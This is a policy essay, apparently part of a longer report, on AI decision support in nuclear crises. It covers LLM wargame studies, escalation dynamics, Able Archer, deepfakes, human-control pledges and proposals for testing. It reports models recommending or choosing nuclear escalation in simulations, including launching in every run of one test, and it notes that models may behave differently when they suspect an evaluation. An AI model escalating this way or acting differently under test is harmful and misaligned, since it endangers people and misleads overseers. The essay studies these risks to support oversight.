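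Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. Payne had added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident turned it into all-out war. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate, yet Payne counted them in the models' totals. That objection seems fair, though the actions GPT-5.2 did choose, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, were still extreme.

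The effect of a deadline is more relevant to nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But a missile warning always comes with a deadline, and a model that had passed only tests without one could behave quite differently during a real warning.

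No model in Payne's game chose one of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Models can recommend restraint in other settings. As advisers in the benchmark, they chose not to escalate in 32 to 58 per cent of answers. Payne's rules probably explain part of the contrast, because the side that escalated further gained territory and a large enough lead won the game.

### Playing, advising and acting on advice

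GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Advise a real country, choosing from five actions (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Lead an imaginary nuclear power through a long game (Payne) | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of games |
| Advise a player who can win safely by launching (Touchent, in English) | Launched in all 90 runs |

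Touchent's test shows that calling a model an adviser doesn't make it cautious. Its prompt said that Alpha's leadership expected to win, and the model's choice was the final move. The benchmark named real countries, described messy situations and set no victory condition. These differences seem to matter more than the adviser label. A model's launch rate in a game is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that it would advise a president to launch.

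Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he expects such models to shape human strategists' discussions more and more.

The benchmark collects genuine recommendations from models but doesn't test how people respond to them. In Tao's missile experiment, volunteers whose AI had been reliable launched more often after it recommended a strike, but the experimenter had manipulated the recommendation. To learn how people respond to genuine advice, researchers would have to show them a model's unedited advice during a simulated crisis and let them decide. Militaries' decision aids are classified, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) notes, so outside researchers would have to build stand-ins. It would be especially useful to test responses to advice to make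 a nuclear threat, which models give far more often than advice to strike.

### Would a military system behave this way?

Critics object that the games invite escalation. Touchent's rules made launching the best move, and Payne's rewarded whoever escalated further. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that the models learned from texts in which strategists discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. This explanation fits the benchmark, where threats were common and nuclear use was rare, though nobody has traced the models' answers to particular training texts.

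The objection weakens the games as forecasts, but they are still relevant because a real staff may also tell its software to find a way to win, and that software will have been trained on much the same books. Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reported a very different result. Given geopolitical scenarios in which they could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. Whether models escalate therefore depends partly on what the experimenter asks.

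Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Touchent's prompt explicitly described an "academic game theory simulation". Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part in the game and may have treated the launch as a harmless move. A model that suspects an evaluation might instead act more cautiously than it would in use, so tests could overstate or understate how aggressive its advice would be. Even a model that gives aggressive advice only when a crisis sounds imaginary could still influence real plans, because military planners spend much of their time on exercises and hypothetical cases.

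The most practical objection is that militaries would adjust their systems before using them. Elbaum and Panter tested such adjustments on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a simplified version of Rivera's game. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Prompting the model to reason privately about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

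Elbaum and Panter's experiment shows that simple changes can help. It covered one model and a neutral starting scenario, with ten simulations per setting, so it is weak evidence about a crisis already under way. It also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost every game against the others, because its opponents came to exploit its restraint. A military that saw such results might decide to make its software less restrained.

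If settings and instructions can shift the advice this far in either direction, testing only the public model is not enough. CSIS proposes that the United States and China agree to test any AI used in nuclear, military or crisis-management decision support before deploying it. The tests would check for a tendency to escalate, different treatment of different countries, invented information and vulnerability to manipulative prompts. They would also check that people still make the decisions. Neither government would have to share its models or classified data.

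This is a sensible minimum, but the proposal doesn't say what would count as passing. Jensen and colleagues say they have not established how much inconsistency is acceptable, and experts disagree about the right action in many of the scenarios. It would be easier to agree on narrower failures, such as recommending a nuclear threat in one run and no escalation in the next. The test should also use the full military system, with its real instructions, documents and time limits.

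### More options, and too many futures

Advice from a model could also make a leader more careful. In a crisis, tired advisers may settle on two or three options, and a model could quickly suggest others, such as a pause, a private message or a smaller military move. A leader could also use it to consider the rival's view, for example by asking how dispersing bombers for safety would look to someone who feared a first strike. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated.

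Militaries are already trying models in the adversary's role. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Its instructions required it to weigh Russian priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation before each move. Panda and Reddie support using models this way, to help human players think through a rival's possible responses, but they reject model-only games as evidence about human behaviour. In a crisis, leaders can use a model to identify fears they hadn't considered, but they can't learn from it whether the rival's leader actually has those fears.

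Leo Keay makes a more ambitious case in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He supplied a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nuclear use usually occurred when a side faced defeat in a regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay wants leaders to treat the results as possible paths rather than a forecast. He reports that human exercises led him to similar conclusions. That is mildly reassuring, but the two sources are not independent because he had given the model lessons from wargames.

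Mapping thousands of possible paths through a crisis can mislead planners about how likely each one is. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and a language model can write a detailed, believable story about almost any disaster. Suppose a planning staff runs 1,000 simulations and 200 end in nuclear use. That 20 per cent is a product of the model, its instructions and the rules of the simulation, but on a briefing slide it could easily be mistaken for the probability of nuclear war.

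This could affect how leaders read a missile warning. In the earlier illustration, the same alert implied a 1 per cent or a 91 per cent chance of attack, depending on how likely an attack had seemed beforehand. Leaders who had spent a week reading simulated attacks might move from the lower figure towards the higher one without learning anything new about their rival. More simulations would not correct the mistake, because they would repeat the same assumptions. The staff would need outside evidence, such as what the rival's forces were doing, and would have to keep it separate from the generated scenarios.

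## How one side's error becomes a crisis between two

Watching a rival's forces is normally a good way to check an alarming forecast. It works less well once a country has raised its own readiness, because the rival may simply be reacting to that.

Suppose software in state A wrongly indicates that state B is preparing to attack. As a precaution, A disperses its bombers and sends mobile missile launchers out of their bases. B's satellites photograph the launchers, but the pictures don't show that a software error prompted the move. B's officers can't rule out an attack, so B raises its readiness too. A's analysts then see B doing roughly what the software had predicted, and A raises its readiness further.

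This is inadvertent escalation, in which states intensify a conflict through actions they did not expect to have that effect. SIPRI's researchers distinguish it from accidental escalation, which is caused by mistaken or unauthorised actions. An AI error can involve both, because A's first move is based on a mistake, but every later move could be a careful decision by people who only want to protect their own forces.

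### Why the response looks like proof

Suppose A's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that B is planning an attack, and then B disperses its bombers. Suppose also that B would do this 90 per cent of the time if it were planning an attack, and 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary week. By Bayes' rule, A's leaders should raise their estimate to 67 per cent.

But A has just dispersed its own bombers, so this isn't an ordinary week. If B would respond to that 80 per cent of the time even with no plan to attack, its response is almost no evidence of such a plan, and the chance that it has one rises only to 11 per cent.

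People may find this correction hard to make because A's leaders know that their own move was defensive and may assume that B knows it too. Software could also miss it, because a system that monitors foreign forces may receive no data about its own country's forces and would then classify B's dispersal as unprovoked. Adding that data, or having someone ask what B has just seen, seems a fairly simple safeguard.

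### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise, Able Archer. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still dispute whether Soviet leaders feared a real attack.

By some accounts, a computer added to Soviet fears. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a 1990 report by a presidential advisory board that had access to American intelligence files. According to the board, RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme for detecting a Western surprise attack, used a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. The model estimated Soviet power by 1984 at just 45 per cent of American power. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the Soviets fed the model selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. A modern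 system could process far more data and still have the same flaw.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. In a memo the National Security Archive has published, he recalled learning on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert. If the order applied across the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready to attack within 30 minutes. Perroots told his commander that the alert was probably a reaction to Able Archer. When the commander asked whether to raise real American readiness, Perroots advised watching and waiting because there was too little evidence to justify raising it.

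The cycle therefore stopped after one step, though partly by luck. According to a later intelligence report, the Soviet alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". This information did not reach Perroots at the time because its source was too sensitive, and he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known. Faster intelligence might have made the outcome worse, which weakens the hope that AI will calm crises by giving leaders more information.

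In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) argues from Eastern bloc sources that the danger was much smaller. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and told their leaders that it did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real release order. Barely a month before the exercise, a senior KGB officer told East German colleagues about RYaN that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

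Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the computer model drove the Soviet alert. The evidence on whether fear drove it is more mixed. American analysts argued in 1984 that a country expecting a nuclear attack would have alerted more than selected air units. The advisory board objected that the analysts had never specified which precautions they would have expected to see. State Department historians conclude that the reason for the Soviet reaction remains unclear. Officers with only a few hours to interpret such an alert are unlikely to do better than historians with access to archives.

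### Conventional software and ambiguous forces

An error in conventional military software could start this kind of sequence. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon gives such software priority over nuclear uses. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches do not cover most of this software.

Suppose targeting software labels a radar only as part of B's air defences, when B also uses the radar to detect nuclear missiles. A's planners approve a conventional strike on it. B could see this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear attack, even though nobody in A has decided anything about nuclear weapons.

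Ambiguous attacks are dangerous, but they don't automatically lead to escalation. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia knew who was attacking and that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so an American attack on the same radar would be much harder to dismiss.

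Ordinary military movements can be ambiguous too. The United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships, and an observer who sees one take off cannot tell what it is carrying. A human planner might therefore keep these bombers on the ground during a crisis. Software that selects the best available aircraft for sinking a ship would account for how a rival might interpret the flight only if its designers had programmed it to do so.

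AI surveillance could also frighten a rival by making its missile launchers and submarines easier to find. A country that expects to lose its weapons may feel pressure to use them first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz doubts that the technology will work so well, because an attacker would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and small underwater drones would struggle to follow submarines and report their positions. SIPRI's researchers agree that large, varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, but they consider the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea more exposed.

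Fear of such surveillance could matter even if the surveillance didn't work. If Pakistan believed that Indian software could find its launchers, it might disperse them earlier in a crisis, and India would then have to judge what the dispersal meant. Countries have more time to discover an error if they keep warheads apart from deployed launchers in peacetime, as China and India typically do. But moving warheads to the launchers during a crisis would itself alarm the other side.

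### A simple feedback model

Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations in which each country arms partly in response to the other. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson was vague about what the equations referred to. This vagueness makes them useful for organising ideas in many settings, but researchers must decide what they measure before testing them. The following model, an illustration in Richardson's tradition, describes military alerts.

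Let *a* and *b* be how far A and B have raised their alert levels above normal, and let *e* be the part of *a* that comes from the false assessment. A adds *g* units of alert for each unit of increase it sees in B, and B adds *h* units for each unit of increase it sees in A.

*a* = *e* + *gb*

*b* = *ha*

Putting the second equation into the first gives:

*a* = *e* / (1 − *gh*)

The table starts with an error worth 10 units. In one exchange, B responds to A and A responds to B.

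| Response strengths | A's alert after 1 exchange | After 3 | After 10 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = *h* = 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| *g* = *h* = 0.9 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| *g* = *h* = 1 | 20 | 40 | 110 | Keeps rising |

If each side responds at half strength, the error grows by a third. At 0.9, it grows to about five times its original size, and if *gh* is 1 or more, the alert keeps rising. Small changes matter most near that limit. Raising both strengths from 0.9 to 0.95 almost doubles A's final alert level, to 103. Either side can prevent this growth by not responding. If B doesn't respond, *h* is zero and A's alert stays at 10. Perroots's advice had roughly this effect in 1983.

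If A discovers its mistake after three exchanges and removes the original 10 units, how quickly its alert falls depends on the response strengths. With both at 0.5, A's alert falls from 13.3 to 3.3 at the next exchange. At 0.9, the alert takes six exchanges to fall from 30 to below 10. At 1, it stays at 40 because each side is now responding to the other's real alert. Even after the software was repaired, that crisis would end only if at least one side responded less strongly, which it might do if it learned how the crisis began.

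No one has measured *g* or *h* for any pair of rivals, and real leaders don't respond in fixed proportions. They may ignore one move and react violently to the next, or they may talk to each other. The model can't forecast a crisis, but it separates the size of the first error from the reactions that enlarge it.

### Stronger responses and faster exchanges

AI could make each side's response stronger or weaker. An overconfident assessment or a list of only forceful options would tend to strengthen it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated lists of options that neglect creative alternatives. Software could also weaken the response by showing that B's bombers had moved an hour after A's.

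The effect of speed depends on how long a correction takes. Suppose A needs six hours to discover its error, and response strengths are 0.9. If each exchange takes two hours, there is time for three before the correction, and A's alert reaches 30. If AI cuts each exchange to 36 minutes, there is time for ten, and the alert reaches 47. At strengths of 0.5, the extra speed makes almost no difference, so faster software is most dangerous between rivals who already react strongly to each other.

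AI could also help A find its error sooner. If it sped up the search and the exchanges by the same proportion, the number of exchanges before the correction would not change. But it may speed up the exchanges more, because software can produce a new assessment in seconds, while people may still have to question the sensor crews and try to reach the rival on a hotline that the rival may not answer.

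### Would faster analysis leave more time to think?

The Arms Control Association expects that AI-enabled warfare "will compress the time available for meaningful human judgment". SIPRI's researchers think a faster war could lead to misperception and overreaction, particularly if a country keeps its nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. Horowitz writes that faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to deliberate. But if leaders fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision, they might adopt launch on warning or authorize officers in advance to use nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles the question.

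Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what sets the deadline. A missile's flight time is fixed, so faster analysis can leave more of that time for thought, though how much depends on when radar can confirm the launch. In a conventional war, the rival's next move sets the deadline, and the rival may be using AI too. Suppose B normally moves every hour and A spends 20 minutes on analysis, which leaves A 40 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to five minutes, A has 55 minutes. But if AI also lets B move every half-hour, A has only 25.

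A commander who gets an assessment 15 minutes early may face pressure to act that much sooner, especially if the military bought the software to move faster than its enemy. This worry therefore seems more justified for conventional fighting than for missile warning. But nobody has shown that AI has shortened the time taken to make a decision in a crisis between nuclear powers.

Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. On this view, countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, would be the most tempted to automate. That is plausible but hard to check, since outsiders know little about either country's warning systems.

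### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might deliberately give up some control to make a threat more believable. A threat to launch a nuclear strike on another nuclear power is often hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could help a state make such a threat believable. The logic resembles a game of chicken in which one driver throws away the steering wheel, so that only the other can avoid the crash. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such automation incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it.

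The experiments tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected either action. In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, on average, when the threat was automated. In a second public experiment, with about 1,060 people and less emphatic wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but there was no significant difference in their willingness to defy it.

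The 117 British Members of Parliament responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent for Putin's threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one, so automation added almost no credibility. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because no one can bargain with a computer. The experiment did not test this explanation.

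The objection to automating a nuclear threat is that it removes room to retreat. In the Estonian scenario, Russia's system could mistake a harmless signal for a NATO missile and launch even though NATO had complied. The more likely such a mistake seems, the less NATO gains by complying. Russia could keep a secret override, but if NATO suspected one, the threat would lose some of its force. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real rival might struggle to confirm this.

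Governments also have good reasons to keep their options open, as Horowitz notes in his article on strategic stability, so the appeal of a threat is only weak evidence that a state will build the system. The argument is still a reason to worry about partial automation, such as a public promise to respond to any attack that an AI system detects. A leader who had promised this would find it harder to dismiss a false alarm.

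### Fabricated media in a crisis

False signals can also come from people outside either military. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, after a terrorist attack that India blamed on Pakistan. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of false claims on X, describes an AI-altered video in which Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to admit that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. One copy got about 825,000 views. According to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*, the channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip and the Times of India reported the admission as real. The channel later removed its video, and the newspaper changed its report.

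Some of the most successful false claims did not involve AI. A post claiming that India had destroyed Karachi port received two million views. Another user supported the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port, and then the port's own account announced heavy damage in a post that the port blamed on a hack. An analyst, or a program that scanned the news, might have mistaken one rumour for ten independent reports.

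There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed a military decision. Pakistan's government could easily check whether its port was on fire. A government would find it harder to check a fake about its rival's intentions, such as a recording of an enemy commander ordering a nuclear alert. The rival's denial would not settle the question, because it would deny a real recording too. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that AI-generated audio of this kind circulated on 10 May 2025, but ISD's study does not mention it and no independent confirmation appears to be public.

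Erin Dumbacher argues in Foreign Affairs that deepfakes combined with automated warning systems could lead to fatal mistakes, according to a summary in Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*. A fake video could make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm, even though it can't make a radar detect a missile. An invented line in an intelligence summary could have much the same effect.

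Fakes could also make it harder for leaders to back down, even if they were not fooled themselves. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) examined a clip in which Trump seemed to say that India had broken the ceasefire. The clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, and if the Pakistani public had believed it, they might have demanded retaliation. Fakes also targeted India. Fact-checkers at BOOM later traced to Pakistan a cluster of accounts spreading deepfakes and other false material about India.

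Corrections were uneven. One deepfake, in which Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan", got a user-written correction on X within a day, but neither of the two most popular copies of the Chaudhry video did. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the fake harder to identify. This is worrying because a military spokesman's words can matter more in a crisis than those of a foreign celebrity or politician. Many users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check claims, but it could not keep up with events.

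Governments can make the problem worse by holding back true information. India did not confirm until June that it had lost fighter jets, so during the fighting, people outside the two governments had little official information to help them tell false reports of losses from true ones.

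## What human control requires in practice

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise usefully rules out a machine that launches by itself, but whether human control stops an error depends on what the human can find out before deciding. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had the final say, and so did the volunteers who ordered a nuclear strike after reading a manipulated AI assessment.

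### What states have promised

In the best-known pledge, Biden and Xi agreed on 16 November 2024 that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The one-sentence pledge doesn't define control or give either side a way to check the other. Scharre and Depp call the pledge a valuable first step.

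France and Britain have promised more, with a stated policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis that reaches a leader. But the policy doesn't specify what the involved person has to do, so an officer who clicks "accept" on a machine's assessment might count as involved. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used similar words for American forces, though each administration can write its own review.

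American law covers less. Under Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, any use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the steps that follow a decision, but it would not prevent a president from deciding on the basis of a false assessment.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a stronger law. According to Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, their bill would require human oversight of every process that informs or executes a nuclear launch and bar federal money for fully autonomous nuclear command systems. Congress had not passed it when Guerra wrote. The funding ban would not cover advisory software, which is not fully autonomous. Guerra supports a legal human-in-the-loop requirement but considers it insufficient.

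The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which is not legally binding. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other countries about them voluntarily.

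No nuclear-armed state voted for the demand for human control at the United Nations, where the count was 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States and China had affirmed the need for human control a year earlier.

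Their reasons differed. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. They were right about the text, which mentions benefits mainly for disarmament. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how much each country discloses. The United States objected more broadly to a companion resolution on military AI in general. Its delegation feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

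At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Resolution 80/23 cites the US-Chinese and French-British pledges and urges other states to make similar ones. It cites none by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The existing pledges are only political statements. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

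### What the promises leave open

Suppose software combines the sensor data and estimates an 85 per cent chance of an attack. Another program ranks three ways to respond. The president has five minutes, picks the top-ranked option and confirms it with codes. A human has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the president may have had no chance to discover that the estimate was wrong.

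| What might happen | US-China statement | French and British policy | US defence act for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Contrary to US policy |
| A machine produces the evidence of an attack | Not covered | A human must be involved | Not covered |
| A machine ranks the options | Not covered | A human must be involved, if the ranking is "critical" | Not covered |
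| The leader has no time to question either | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which also includes the hardware and software that make this possible. The US-China statement protects the authority, but Shanahan thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true".

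Human control is becoming a more urgent question. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission. The stated use was analysing and interpreting large streams of data, which could mean anything from maintenance records to warning data. Kimball also worries about oversight of the plans that people prepare long before a crisis. A president who has a few minutes to choose a plan can hardly re-examine how software helped to write it.

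In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments or needed AI to keep up with fast-moving events. One way to answer is to list what people in the warning chain must be able to do and test whether they can do it.

### Five requirements that an inspector could test

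Most of the errors described so far would have been easier to catch if people had been able to do five things.

| What people must be able to do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| See the source of each claim | Pick claims at random from old assessments and time an officer finding and reading the sources |
| Reach the raw sensor data | Put a false attack into the merged display during a drill and see whether the crew exposes it |
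| Know the system's error rate | Ask officers for the rate and the conditions behind it, then compare their answers with the test records |
| Get an assessment from outside the model | Replay old cases through both channels and count how often both make the same mistake |
| Refuse to endorse the output without penalty | Give crews some wrong assessments, count the refusals and check later what happened to those who refused |

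**Sources.** Linking claims to their source documents would mainly help people catch invented or misread intelligence. The Chinese ship report is the best evidence for such links, because officials found the mistake as soon as they looked at the underlying material. Someone still has to read the linked document, since a model can cite a real one that doesn't support the claim.

An officer who needs 30 seconds to check a claim could check about six in the three minutes before a warning team reports, and another twelve before the president hears a recommendation. Most of an assessment with fifty linked claims would therefore go unchecked. It would help if the software marked the few claims on which its conclusion depended. Inspectors could test the marking by removing each claim and seeing whether the conclusion changed.

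**Access to raw data** has the strongest historical support of these requirements, because officers identified the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false by checking with the sensor stations. It protects against faults anywhere between the sensor and the screen, but not against a fault in the sensor itself or against mistaking a correctly detected, harmless rocket for a threat. As Agahi points out, judging whether a launch is a threat also requires political and military context.

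The call or comparison itself is quick, but officers would need regular practice to do it well, because they may forget how to read a radar track if they normally see only a merged picture. The people who brief the president need this access, but the president doesn't.

A published error rate should discourage both blind trust and blanket distrust, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Players in the tabletop exercise asked for accuracy statistics they didn't have, while West Point cadets relied more on a system described as well tested, even though its advice was no more accurate. An error rate therefore helps only if officers also know where it came from.

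Measuring a launch-detection system's miss rate can take decades, although displaying it takes only a few seconds. A system that misses one launch in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of detecting 3,000 in a row. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 launches without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower than one in 1,000. At the rates Sodders reported, the Space Force sees five or six real launches a month, so collecting 3,000 would take about 46 years, whereas it could collect 3,000 false tracks in two weeks. Using old logs would shorten the wait, but a major software update would make the earlier results weaker evidence.

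The display should give separate rates for missed launches and false alarms. It should also show that nobody has measured an error rate for the judgment that a nuclear attack is under way.

**A separate assessment.** A second, separate assessment guards against errors with a shared cause, where one mistake makes several sources appear to agree. In the earlier illustration, when both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real was 91 per cent, but this fell to about 1 per cent when both signals passed through one faulty model. The support for this requirement comes mostly from that calculation and from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

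Militaries can measure how independent two channels are by counting how often both are wrong on the same replayed cases. Suppose each is wrong in 20 of 400 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong together about once. If they are wrong together 16 times, the second channel catches only four of the first one's 20 mistakes, so its agreement is weak evidence that the first is right. Two models trained on the same records could easily fail in this way, as could a human team that had seen the model's answer before giving its own.

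Using a second team is probably the most expensive requirement, since it may need additional staff on duty around the clock. It needn't take longer, because both teams can work at the same time. But commanders have to decide in advance what to do when the teams disagree, or resolving the disagreement will use up the time they had hoped to save.

Refusal here means that an officer declines to endorse a machine's assessment, which is different from disobeying a launch order. Protecting officers who refuse is meant to reduce deference to machine output. Petrov was reprimanded, and groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop were reluctant to reopen settled questions. Both are reasons to expect that protection would help, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it does.

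An officer who is free to refuse may also reject a true warning. Commanders could reduce that danger by sending the machine's assessment and the officer's objection up the chain together, so that one doubtful person can't block an alert. This would complicate the briefing for a president who already has little time.

### How a fail-safe review works

Someone has to check that requirements like these are met and look for failures nobody has thought of. One method is the fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination. Reviewers look for ways nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of a weapon. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, led such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

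Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to extend these reviews to AI. Past reviewers could usually assume that systems behave as designed, that people make the important judgments, and that testing can show whether a technology works. AI weakens all three assumptions. Williams also wants to know where AI is used, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

That inventory may be the most valuable part. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case was helping an analyst at a special operations headquarters, so a review limited to the nuclear command system would have missed it. A review that traced important claims back to their origin might have found it. Such a review could cover much of the military, so reviewers would have to concentrate on information that could reach nuclear commanders in a crisis.

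Fail-safe reviews have a practical advantage over treaties because a country can carry one out alone, without trusting or inspecting a rival. But the findings will mostly be secret, so the rival learns little. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Williams writes that the people who build frontier AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years suits hardware better than software that changes every few months, so militaries would need to repeat at least part of the review after each major update.

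### Testing before deployment

The framework proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would apply earlier, while officials are still deciding whether to adopt a system. Its tests for invented information and for tired operators would be combined with simulated attacks on the software, known as red-teaming, to measure how both the operators and the model behave under attack. Scrutiny would increase with the stakes, so a program that models warhead ageing would receive less than one that helps interpret missile warnings.

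Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would run the assessments. The memo would also give that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs. Including them is sensible because testers have more influence before the military has paid for a system. However, Strategic Command would help judge tools that it wants to use. Outside reviewers like those in the fail-safe review could correct for that.

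The memo proposes no pass mark, and without one the test results are only advisory. Strategic Command already sets such marks for its radio links and treats a connection rate below 96 per cent as unacceptable. A useful rule for decision-support software would set the marks before testing begins, include real crews in the tests, and give someone outside the program the power to block it. The marks should apply to the crew and software together, because a model that invents one claim in 200 may be acceptable if crews catch nearly all of the invented claims but dangerous if they catch half.

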